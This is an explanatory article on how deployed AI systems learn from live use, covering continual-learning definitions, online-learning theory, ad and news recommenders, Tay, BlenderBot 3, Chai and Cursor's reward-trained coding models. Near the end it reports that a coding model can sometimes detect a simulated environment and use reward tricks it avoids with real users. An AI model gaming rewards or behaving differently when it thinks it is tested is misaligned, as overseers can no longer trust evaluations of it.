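# How deployed AI systems learn from live use, and what it risks

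## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to keep learning?

Learning in deployment means that an AI system keeps changing after its release because of what happens while people use it. Large AI models do not ordinarily work this way. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding assistants, contains billions of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to text. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on examples or tasks, measure how far its outputs fall short, and adjust the weights slightly so that similar attempts come out better. Running the trained model to answer people's requests is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

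Some kinds of training score each output with a number, called a reward, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They can test a checkpoint, release it, or go back to it if a later one turns out worse.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) simplifies the usual life cycle to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Firms still learn from their customers, but in batches. They collect feedback for weeks or months, train a new version offline, test it and release it, so testers examine the same weights that customers later use. The Initiative contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Six months after release, its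 users are working with different weights from the ones that passed the tests. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, noted that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, though some narrower products and memory features had some of this ability.

### Four ways a released system can change

Weights are only one of the places where a change can sit. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system by its internal state, which is everything that shapes the next response apart from the new input: the conversation so far, any stored notes, the weights themselves. In a frozen system the state never changes, so a given question has the same range of likely answers for every user on every day. They sort the systems that do change into three levels:

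- **In-context (CL1).** Information builds up over the turns of one conversation, and the system loses it when the conversation ends.
- **Storage-based (CL2).** The system writes notes to an external store and retrieves them in later conversations. The weights stay fixed.
- **Parameter-based (CL3).** Experience after release changes the weights or other internal settings, and the change carries over into later conversations.

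On this scale, an ordinary chatbot with fixed weights already learns, but only briefly. Stored information and weight changes can each be limited to one user or shared across all users.

A released product can also change because the developer replaces the model with a new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude this from continual learning, along with fine-tuning (further training) that a user deliberately starts, because these one-off acts are not continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. By contrast, *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), counts the revision of deployed models in successive versions as a continual-learning problem, since each round of training can erode what earlier rounds established. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the field by its aim, growing competence as the world changes, and compares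 prompt edits with weight changes on equal terms. These definitions follow from what each group studies. Earlier abilities can be lost however long the gap between versions, while a group concerned with testing has good reason to care whether someone can test each change.

The line between releasing new models and continual learning can be thin. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, reports that the company ships a new checkpoint of its coding model as often as every five hours, after training on users' reactions to the current one and running a set of tests. Formally, each checkpoint is a new release with fixed weights that somebody can examine. But the process repeats around the clock on fresh experience, and a developer who rejects a suggestion in the morning may by evening be using weights that reflect the rejection.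 Defining continual learning by the number of hours between updates wouldn't settle which side of the line this falls on. It seems most sensible to treat the product as weight-level learning that keeps one useful feature of a release, a short pause in which testing is possible.

### One correction, followed through

Suppose a team names its database columns with underscores, as in `customer_id`. A coding assistant writes `customerId`, and a developer tells it to follow the team's rule.

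If only the conversation changes, the correction stays in the context window, the text that the model processes when it produces an answer. The assistant will probably get the next column right, but the correction won't help a colleague, or the same developer in a new session. To undo the correction, the developer only has to start a new session.

Stored notes last longer, and where they are kept determines who benefits. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds for its coding assistant. People write one kind in a project instructions file, which the team shares through version control. The assistant writes the other kind from users' corrections, and those notes stay on one machine. Both are plain text that a user can edit or delete. The code-hosting company GitHub has a similar feature, Copilot Memory. It can save a naming rule as a fact about the repository, available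 to everyone who uses the feature there, while a personal preference applies only to that user. GitHub (2026) announced in May that the request for permission to save a memory now shows which kind it will be. Repository owners can delete a fact, and the system removes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. Notes are only more text for the model to process, and Anthropic warns that strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially when instructions are vague or conflict.

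A weight update would make the rule part of the model, so there would be no note to load. Developers could limit the update to one person by using an adapter, a small set of added weights that they train while the main model stays fixed. *Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026) describes such a system, built around a small open model with an adapter of about 1.1 million weights. The system updated the adapter after each interaction, so the next request used the new weights. Running the update on the server that had produced the answer, and keeping the intermediate calculations in memory, cut the total time by about a third compared with sending the text to a separate trainer. Peak memory during serving rose from about 3 to 16 gibibytes for the longer answers. The experiment used six recorded questions and measured only time and memory use, so it doesn't show whether such an update would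 teach the model the naming rule.

Undoing a weight update is much harder than deleting a note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. The remaining option is to restore an earlier checkpoint or discard the adapter, which also removes everything else learned since. Even that requires a saved copy, and Derehag's faster setup did not save one after each update. If the update changed weights that all customers share, the model might also apply the team's rule when working for programmers elsewhere who follow the opposite rule.

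When the developer trains a new version, the correction is one record in a large collection and may have no visible effect. Any effect arrives months later and for everybody, and the developer can reverse it by reinstating the old version. It is doubtful that such a record belongs in the collection at all. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted users' complaints and corrections from real conversations and had a model judge whether each should apply to all future users who asked the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should. A human reviewer checked 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86.1%. One example of a correction that should not apply to everyone came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then added that it should be vegan. The naming rule is similar, because it suits the team but not the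 general public.

### Feedback, reward and on-policy data

Users supply two kinds of evidence about how well a system did. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from behaviour, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a request, or leaving. Remarks made during a chat fall somewhere between, but researchers generally class them as implicit because the user is working on the task, not filling in a rating. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts five categories of these remarks: praise, a rephrased request, a remark that the answer was wrong, a remark that also says how to fix it, and a request for missing information.

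These kinds of feedback differ in how much information they contain. A correction such as "Use underscores" gives the right answer, while a rejected suggestion shows only that one answer failed. A user who never saw a suggestion gives no feedback on it. Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the spam filter as an example of such selective feedback, since users can correct it only on the emails that reach their inbox. Turning feedback into a reward discards more detail. A developer might score an accepted suggestion 1 and a rejected one −1, which leaves no record that the user wanted underscores.

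Training on rewards also requires on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the model now in training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that their method of calculating an update is valid only for such data. After an update, the existing records describe the previous version. If the assistant has stopped writing `customerId`, yesterday's rejections of that name concern a mistake it no longer makes, and there is no record yet of how users respond to the names it now writes. The firm has to give users the new version to get that record, which is much of the reason short cycles are appealing.

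### Online learning in the strict sense

Engineers now use "online learning" loosely. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies it to repeated rounds of deploying a model, collecting records of its use, training on a server and deploying again. In the older mathematical theory the learner makes one prediction, sees the outcome, updates, and only then makes the next prediction. There is no separate training period. The simplest update rule is online gradient descent:

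w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇ℓ(w(t))

Here w(t) is the weight, or list of weights, in round t. The loss ℓ measures how bad that round's prediction was. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply, so subtracting it moves the weights towards a lower loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Orabona opens with a guessing game that fits the naming example well. Here the assistant has a single weight w, its estimate of the probability that the developer wants underscores in the next name. The outcome y is 1 if the developer does and 0 if not. The loss is (w − y)², so its gradient is 2(w − y). The estimate starts at 0.5, and a learning rate of 0.25 moves it halfway to each outcome. In the third round, the developer is working on an old file with a different convention.

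| Round | Estimate w | Outcome y | Loss | Gradient | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2500 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.7656 | 1.75 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 1 | 0.3164 | −1.125 | 0.7188 |

The total loss is 1.3945. Most of it comes from the exception in round 3, which also lowers the estimate and so increases the loss in round 4. A smaller learning rate would have reduced the exception's effect but slowed progress in the first two rounds.

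The theory's measure of performance is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For squared loss, the best fixed choice is the average outcome, which is 0.75 here. It would have lost 0.0625 in each of three rounds and 0.5625 in the other, for a total of 0.75. The learner's total loss was 1.3945, so its regret is 1.3945 − 0.75 = 0.6445.

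Four rounds are too few to show much, because the theory is about the long run. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a bound for gradient descent whose steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t. After T rounds, regret is at most (3/2)GD√T, where D is the greatest distance between two permitted choices and G is the steepest possible gradient. In the naming game D is 1 and G is 2, so the bound is 3√T. For four rounds the bound is 6, which is useless because the total loss cannot exceed 4. For 10,000 rounds it is 300, or 0.03 a round. The learner's average loss therefore approaches that of the best fixed choice, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The proof requires convex losses, meaning roughly that the graph of the loss is bowl-shaped. The guarantee does not apply to a language model that updates after every message, because the loss of a large neural network is not convex in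 its weights.

A second gap between the theory and a product with users is that users may react to what the system does. This gap would remain even if the losses were convex. Orabona's results for the guessing game still hold when the environment reacts, since they allow an opponent who picks each number after seeing the guess. But the results mean something different in that case, because standard regret compares the learner with a fixed choice on the losses that actually occurred, and those losses may be a response to what the learner did earlier.

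Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, prove the point with a construction that can be adapted to the assistant. Suppose the assistant can make either bold or cautious suggestions, and each rejection counts as a loss of 1. Its first suggestion is bold. The developer accepts it, but it breaks the program, so the developer stops trusting the assistant and rejects the next 99 suggestions whatever they contain. The assistant has lost 99, but its standard regret is zero, because after that first suggestion the developer would have rejected cautious suggestions too. If the assistant had been cautious from the start, the developer would have accepted all 100.

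Arora and colleagues use the term "policy regret" for the difference between 99 and 0. It compares the learner with one that made a single fixed choice from the beginning, and it includes how the environment would have reacted to that choice. They prove that an algorithm that receives only the losses of its own actions cannot guarantee that policy regret will grow more slowly than the number of rounds if the environment has unlimited memory. If the environment's memory is limited, an algorithm can achieve this slower growth by holding each choice fixed for a run of rounds longer than that memory, then learning from the average loss over the run. For a product whose users form habits over months, each run would also have to last for months.

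## Which AI systems already learn from their users?

Advertising and recommendation systems have learned from live users for well over a decade, much as the theory of online learning describes. An ad system estimates the chance of a click, shows the ad, and usually records within moments whether the user clicked. The result is a yes or no, so nobody has to interpret it.

### Predicting clicks on search ads

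*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described the system that Google used to predict clicks on ads in its search results. An auction determines which ads appear, in what order and at what price, based partly on the estimated probability that the user will click on each ad.

The model is far simpler than a language model. It turns each pairing of a search and an ad into a long list of features, drawn from the query, the text of the ad and other data about the ad. Nearly all the features are absent from any one pairing. Each feature has a weight, and in the simplest case the model adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the sum s into a probability:

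p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Let y be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. For each feature that is present, the gradient of the loss is p − y. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of a click (p = 0.05). If the user doesn't click, the gradient is 0.05 and the update lowers the weights. If the user does click, the gradient is −0.95 and the update raises the weights by 19 times as much, at the same learning rate. The loss is convex here, so this kind of model can have the regret guarantees that language models lack.

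Google's system had billions of weights and learned from each example once, as clicks and non-clicks streamed in. Copies of the trained model then went to many data centres to answer requests. One difficulty was that some features turn up constantly and others hardly ever. If all the learning rates shrink together over time, a rare feature gets only small updates by the time it first appears. McMahan and colleagues therefore gave each weight its own learning rate:

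η = α / (β + √(sum of that weight's past squared gradients))

Engineers tune the constants α and β. With β set to 1, a weight whose squared gradients add up to 1 has a learning rate of α/2. If they add up to 10,000, the rate is α/101, so the same prediction error moves that weight about a fiftieth as far.

On a representative data set, separate learning rates reduced a measure of ranking errors by 11.2%, where the team considered 1% a large gain. The measure is roughly the chance that the model ranks an unclicked ad above a clicked one. Both models learned online, so the result doesn't show how much Google gained from online learning itself.

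### Contextual bandits for news

Click predictors also get selective feedback. If one underrates a new ad, the auction may not show the ad, so the predictor gets no data to correct its mistake. Bandit algorithms address this by sometimes choosing an option because they have little evidence about it. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. A contextual bandit also uses information about the user and the options.

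*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a contextual bandit algorithm designed for the main news panel on Yahoo's front page. Editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour, so there was always little evidence about the newest ones. In each round, the algorithm receives a description of the user and the available articles, and picks one article to feature. A click counts as 1 and no click as 0. The algorithm updates its estimates before the next round, but it doesn't learn how the user would have responded to the other articles.

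The LinUCB algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated click rate and shows the article with the highest total. Suppose an established article has an estimated rate of 5% and a bonus of half a percentage point, while a new one has an estimated rate of 4% and a bonus of 3 points. LinUCB shows the new article, because its total is 7% and the established one's is 5.5%. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm collects more data on the new article, and if that article's true rate is 4%, LinUCB soon returns to the established one. A cruder method, ε-greedy, shows a random article in a fixed share of rounds and the one with the highest estimated rate in the rest.

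Li and colleagues tested these methods on past records rather than on the live page. In May 2009 Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors. The researchers replayed about 36 million of these events, and kept an event only if the algorithm under test picked the article that the visitor had seen. LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% higher than that of an ε-greedy method that ignored who the user was. But an ε-greedy method that used information about the user gained 10.8%, so most of the improvement came from personalisation. Careful exploration mattered more when data was scarce. When the methods learned from only 1% of the data, the best version of LinUCB gained 20.1% and the best version of ε-greedy gained 8.8%.

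The replay method is reliable only if visits are independent of one another, so it can't detect the delayed reactions that Arora and colleagues described. For example, if a run of sensational headlines made readers stop using the news panel, the records of random articles would not show it.

### Updates every few minutes at ByteDance

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) described a much larger system at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. They argued that recommenders need fresh data more than language models do, because language changes slowly while a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next.

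Monolith's models usually take up several terabytes. Most of that is embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one user, video or other item. The rest is the weights of a neural network that all predictions share. One group of servers trains continuously on users' actions, and another answers requests. At intervals of minutes, the training servers send over only the embeddings that have changed. If 100,000 embeddings of 4 kilobytes each change in a minute, that comes to about 400 megabytes. The shared weights change more slowly, and the system copies them once a day, when traffic is lowest. A click can therefore affect the embeddings used to answer requests within minutes, but it can't affect the shared weights used there until the next daily copy.

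Before training, the system has to match each action with the data behind the recommendation that prompted it. A shopper may take days to buy an item, so Monolith keeps unmatched records on disk until the action arrives.

Liu and colleagues measured the value of frequent updates using a week of public data on display ads. They trained a model on the first five days, then simulated online learning over the last two. The table gives the AUC, the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one (guessing would score 50).

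| Time between updates | Online learning | Batch training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Online learning did better each time, but by less than half a point, and shortening the interval from an hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02. A live A/B test, which splits users at random between two versions, showed a far larger gain. Over seven days, an ad model that learned online had an AUC 14.0% to 18.1% higher than a batch-trained one. Liu and colleagues don't report how old the batch model was, and almost any model that learns online would do better than a batch model that was old enough. The advantage of online learning seems real, but its size is uncertain. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the interval should be as short as possible goes further than the simulation supports.

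Although Monolith updates every few minutes, it saves a full copy of its training state only once a day. Liu and colleagues calculated that if each of 1,000 servers had a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one would fail about every ten days, and the system would lose a day of feedback from roughly 15,000 of its 15 million daily users. That loss is acceptable for a recommender, but nobody could use the daily copies to restore most of the versions that users encountered.

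### Recommenders in 2026

Continual updating is now common enough in this industry that experiments use it as the baseline. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) describes a test of the model that ranks search results on the home page of Shopee, an online marketplace. Shopee compared its existing model, which had been learning continually for more than six months, with a new model that had extra pretraining and learned from the same daily stream of data. Each served over ten million users for two weeks in the first half of 2026. The new model raised the value of goods sold per user by 1.75% and advertising revenue per user by 1.53%. When Shopee switched back for a week after the launch, those figures fell by 1.21% and 1.50%. Since both models learned from live use, the test measured the benefit of the new design. Shopee's daily schedule is much slower than Monolith's, so the industry has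 not simply moved towards ever shorter intervals between updates.

Engineers also use live behaviour to help decide how to design these models. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an automated system that proposes changes to the ranking models behind content and video feeds. Promising changes go through live A/B tests and then a launch review. In nine such reviews, the changes improved measures such as total viewing time. These results cover only changes that reached review, so they do not show how often the system's proposals fail.

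### Chatbots that learned in public

Conversation is harder to learn from than clicks. No single action shows whether a reply was good, and users judge a system's replies and also write text that it might copy. Three well-known chatbots have a reputation for learning from the public, but what changed inside each one was quite different.

**Tay.** Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. It posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours before Microsoft withdrew it for racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and many people remember it as a model that internet users corrupted within a day.

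The evidence for that account is weak. *TayAndYou*, a sceptical analysis on Smerity.com, argues that many of the most notorious tweets were near copies of older posts, which suggests that they came from data Microsoft had used before the launch. Tay would also repeat phrases that users sent it, which requires no learning. The analysis concludes that Tay may have done no online learning. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016) accepts that Microsoft designed the system to incorporate text from its conversations, but objects to the word "learning". A program can store and reuse text without changing its weights, and Microsoft released few technical details at the time, so it is unclear whether weight updates played any part. Tay is therefore poor evidence about how quickly learning from users can corrupt a model's weights, though it is good evidence that people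 will attack a public bot that reuses what they write.

**BlenderBot 3.** Meta was much clearer about how its own chatbot would learn. It opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. The model had 175 billion weights, could search the internet, and kept a long-term memory of its conversations. Meta presented it as a system that would improve through use. According to a footnote in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), training would take place "in successive large batches" and the model "is not updated online".

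Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the chatbot had produced antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Its weights had not changed since the launch, so its new users could not have trained it to do this. The likelier sources are its original training, the web pages it retrieved, and the conversations themselves. In *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022), research director Joelle Pineau gave early figures from 70,000 conversations. Users who left feedback had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate and 1.36% as nonsensical. The feedback covered 260,000 messages, so even rates this low produce plenty of bad examples for journalists to find.

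*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta later used data from BlenderBot 3's public site to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. The full collection had grown to more than 353,000 conversations. An automatic classifier flagged about 30% of participants as having sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. Meta could not have the model imitate everyone, so it paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages. It combined their judgements with users' own feedback to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained the chatbot to produce more replies that scored well and fewer that scored badly.

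Human judges rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, against 85.3% for the original. Public use did change this chatbot's weights, though in a batch and with a lot of paid help, so we can't tell from the result how well the method would have worked with users' feedback alone.

**Chai.** The third company, Chai, runs an app on which people talk to artificial friends and fictional characters. It applied what it learned sooner, and without retraining its chatbot. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with a chatbot of six billion weights that they had trained further on novels and other literature. They also used 50 million partial conversations from the app, with records of what the user did next, to train a separate, smaller model that predicts whether a reply will keep the user engaged.

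When a user sends a message, the chatbot writes four possible replies. The smaller model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Irvine and colleagues compared three versions of the smaller model with the chatbot alone, using separate groups of new users over 30 days.

| What the scorer predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
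|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting that the conversation would continue increased conversation length the most and retention the least. Two reasonable ways of inferring engagement from behaviour therefore led to noticeably different products.

Only the scorer learned in Chai's experiment. The chatbot's weights stayed fixed, and the researchers left for future work a cycle of retraining both models in turn on new conversations. Users' past behaviour still affected every reply that later users saw, so checking only whether a company has updated its language model would miss this kind of learning.

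### Robots and vehicles

Robots and vehicles can learn from use through a process often called fleet learning. When a machine handles a situation badly or a person has to take over, it records what happened and sends the recording to its manufacturer. Engineers combine recordings from many machines, train a new version of the software, test it and send it to the whole fleet. One robot's failure to grasp an object can then help other robots grasp it, even if they have never handled it before.

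Fleet learning normally uses batch updates, and there are good reasons to keep it that way. A car that tries an uncertain manoeuvre may injure someone, whereas a recommender that explores does little harm by showing a dull article. Physical failures are also hard to label. If a person takes the wheel, the recording shows that they intervened, but not necessarily that the car was about to make a mistake. Fleet learning therefore depends heavily on people or other software to sort the recordings before training.

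### General-purpose assistants

Developers of general-purpose assistants have plenty of users and feedback, but there is much less evidence that they update weights from live use than there is for recommenders. A difference in what the systems learn, and from what feedback, helps explain why. Much of what Monolith learns from a click goes into embeddings for particular users and items, and the result of the next recommendation arrives soon afterwards. An assistant's main model uses the same weights for everyone, across tasks as different as tax questions and poetry, and a good answer may leave no trace in the user's behaviour. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that researchers had yet to make learning in use robust enough to build into current large language models, despite strong incentives to do so. The field changes quickly, so this is firm evidence about 2025 but only a starting presumption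 about December 2026.

Developers have documented several weaker forms of learning. Anthropic's and GitHub's coding assistants store notes. Wilf-Townsend adds that Claude writes summaries for itself during long sessions to preserve some of their content. The coding company Replit used production records to improve its 2026 agent without changing the model's weights, so the improvement must have come from the instructions, tools and other software around the model.

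Companies also train models on users' feedback, but usually in batches. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as one training signal for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it released as an ordinary new version. The clearest examples of rapid weight updates are Cursor's coding models: Composer, described earlier, and Tab, which the company updates several times a day. Both do a narrower job than a general assistant, and programmers' reactions to code suggestions resemble clicks more than most responses to a chatbot do.

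Large laboratories are rumoured to train a new checkpoint of their main assistant every day on the previous day's conversations, but the evidence is weak. Users sometimes notice that an assistant has started to answer differently, yet a developer can change its behaviour overnight by editing its standing instructions, altering its memory or switching to a version that finished training weeks before. Terms of service may permit training on conversations, but they don't show whether a particular conversation ever reached a model, or how many months that took. Good evidence would be a developer's own account of which data it uses, whether the weights change and how often. Cursor has published such an account. Without one from the developer of a general-purpose assistant, daily learning from its users is only a possibility.

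## How does a product turn live use into a changed model?

Cursor has described two learning loops. One improves Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and lets them accept it by pressing the Tab key. The other improves Composer, an agent that carries out requests written in ordinary language by reading files, running commands and changing code over many steps. In both loops, the company records how people respond to the current checkpoint, turns those responses into rewards, uses the rewards to calculate new weights, and releases them as a new checkpoint. The people who use the new checkpoint then supply the data for the next round.

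### From a keystroke to a reward

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which came to more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. To learn from a request, the company needs a single record of the code the model received, the suggestion it produced (if any), the checkpoint used, and what the programmer did next. The record must include the checkpoint because the method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained.

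Next, somebody has to decide what each response is worth. If an accepted suggestion earned a point and a rejected one cost nothing, the model would get the most reward by showing something at every keystroke. Jackson and colleagues avoid this by making rejections costly. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

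0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company sets this threshold by choosing the rewards, which here let one accepted suggestion make up for three rejected ones. If it thought interruptions did more harm, it could use 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

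Tab's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on whether it can lead to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Size matters because a simple count of acceptances treats a closing bracket and a finished function alike. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this problem in Copilot, which the company first optimised for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub came to think that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began counting the accepted characters that stayed in the code.

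A simpler way to avoid unwelcome suggestions is to leave the main model unchanged and filter its suggestions before the user sees them. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot did this with a small model that had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the small model's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Like the scorer in Chai's app, such a filter can learn while the main model stays fixed. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself, because the main model has a much richer representation of the code than 11 inputs can provide.

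### The policy gradient

For a click predictor like Google's, every outcome shows whether the estimate was too high or too low. But when a programmer rejects a suggestion from Tab, the rejection doesn't show which of the many possible alternatives would have been better. Engineers also can't calculate a gradient in the ordinary way, because no formula links the model's weights to the programmer's decision.

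Policy gradient methods get round this by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and here the policy is the Tab model. Because its output is partly random, it tries different actions in similar situations. The method then makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely. In symbols:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

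Here θ is the model's weights and J is its average reward. The situation s is the state of the programmer's code, and the action a is a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The model takes that action with probability π(a | s), and R is the reward that follows. ∇ log π gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The reward scales that move, and a negative reward reverses it. E is the average over the situations and actions that arise when people use the current model. The logarithm divides each move by the action's probability, so an action isn't reinforced more just because the model takes it often.

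Engineers can use the formula without knowing how programmers make decisions. They only need to record what the model did and what reward followed. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the more usual arrangement, in which a separate reward model scores each output. Tab's loop uses the programmer's own reaction instead.

Suppose that a single weight w controls whether Tab makes a suggestion in one kind of situation, and that Tab shows one with probability q = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). The weight starts at 0, so q is 50%. The gradient of log q with respect to w is 1 − q, which is 0.5 at this starting point. The situation arises 1,000 times, and programmers accept the suggestion 10% of the time.

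| What happened | Times | Reward | Push on the weight, each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shown | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shown and accepted | 50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 18.75 |
| Shown and rejected | 450 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −56.25 |

The average push is −37.5 / 1,000, or −0.0375. With a learning rate of 1, the weight falls to −0.0375 and the probability of showing the suggestion falls from 50% to about 49.1%. If programmers had accepted 40% of the time, the average would have been +0.0375 and the probability would have risen to about 50.9%.

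Any single record can be misleading. Each of the 50 acceptances moved the weight in the wrong direction, three times as far as a rejection moved it in the right direction. Only the average over many records is reliable, so the method suits a product with hundreds of millions of requests a day.

Once q has fallen to 1% in this example, the same 1,000 occasions produce only ten suggestions, and so only ten reactions to learn from. If programmers began to want the suggestion, Tab would be slow to adapt. LinUCB's bonus for uncertainty is designed to prevent this, but the basic policy gradient has no equivalent.

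### Why the data has to be fresh

The data has to be on-policy because the formula averages over what the current model does. Suppose that after many updates q has fallen to 20%, but engineers reuse the records from when it was 50%. With 10% acceptance, the correct average push is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.15) = −0.024. The old records include too many times when Tab showed the suggestion, so they give 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.15) = −0.06, which is 2.5 times the correct value. In a real model, where the same weights affect many situations, such errors can also send an update in the wrong direction.

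Engineers can correct for this by reducing each old record's influence, here by multiplying that influence by 0.2/0.5. But for a long output, they must multiply together one such ratio for every word or part of a word, and the product soon becomes extremely large or small.

Cursor responded by shortening the cycle. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. That allows 12 to 16 updates a day, with roughly 25 to 33 million requests available for each.

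The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore barely rose (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old model had made 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487. That is a real improvement for someone trying to concentrate, and it is what the reward was designed to produce, but it isn't evidence that Tab became better at writing code.

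Jackson and colleagues compare the new model only with the previous one, so we also can't tell from their figures how much of the gain came from learning several times a day. GitHub improved a similar feature, Copilot's next edit suggestions, partly through reinforcement learning (the general name for training on rewards), and released the results in a few major updates.

### From one suggestion to a whole session

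Composer's loop is harder to run because its users rarely give a plain yes or no. Software in the editor records what people do, and in each cycle the company collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from sessions with the current checkpoint. The company then turns this data into rewards, using signs such as whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user expresses dissatisfaction in the next message. The update changes all of Composer's weights, not just an adapter.

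Outsiders can see how the loop works but not exactly what it encourages, because Cursor has not published the full reward. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to discuss the reward signal in a spring 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a few components of the reward used in simulated training, including the quality of the model's communication and a penalty for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished.

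### Simulated users and real ones

Most of Composer's training happens in simulation, where the model works on copies of software projects and its mistakes harm nobody. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulation reproduces the computer well but the user badly. A virtual machine can run the same commands as a real one, but a developer may make a vague request, interrupt, or turn out to want something else. As one measure of this vagueness, the technical report gives a median description length of 390 characters for tasks from Cursor's own engineers, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

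If a second model played the user, Composer would learn to satisfy that model, even where it differs from real developers. According to Cassano, a model can also sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and it then tries to get a better reward with tricks that it doesn't use with real users.

Simulation allows many attempts at the same task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the model for Cursor during training, said 16 or 128 attempts is typical. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.75, so training can treat a success as 0.25 better than expected and a failure as 0.75 worse. A live user provides only one attempt, so a low reward may mean that the answer was bad or that the request was impossible. More data can average out this noise, and Jackson and colleagues report that the live loop needs large batches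 to make progress.

The live loop also wastes computing power. If all the data must come from the current checkpoint, the training chips sit idle while users respond to it. Each training step in the live loop takes about five hours. Training Composer 2 in simulation took only 5 to 15 minutes per step, because its engineers let training overlap with new attempts and accepted data from slightly older checkpoints.

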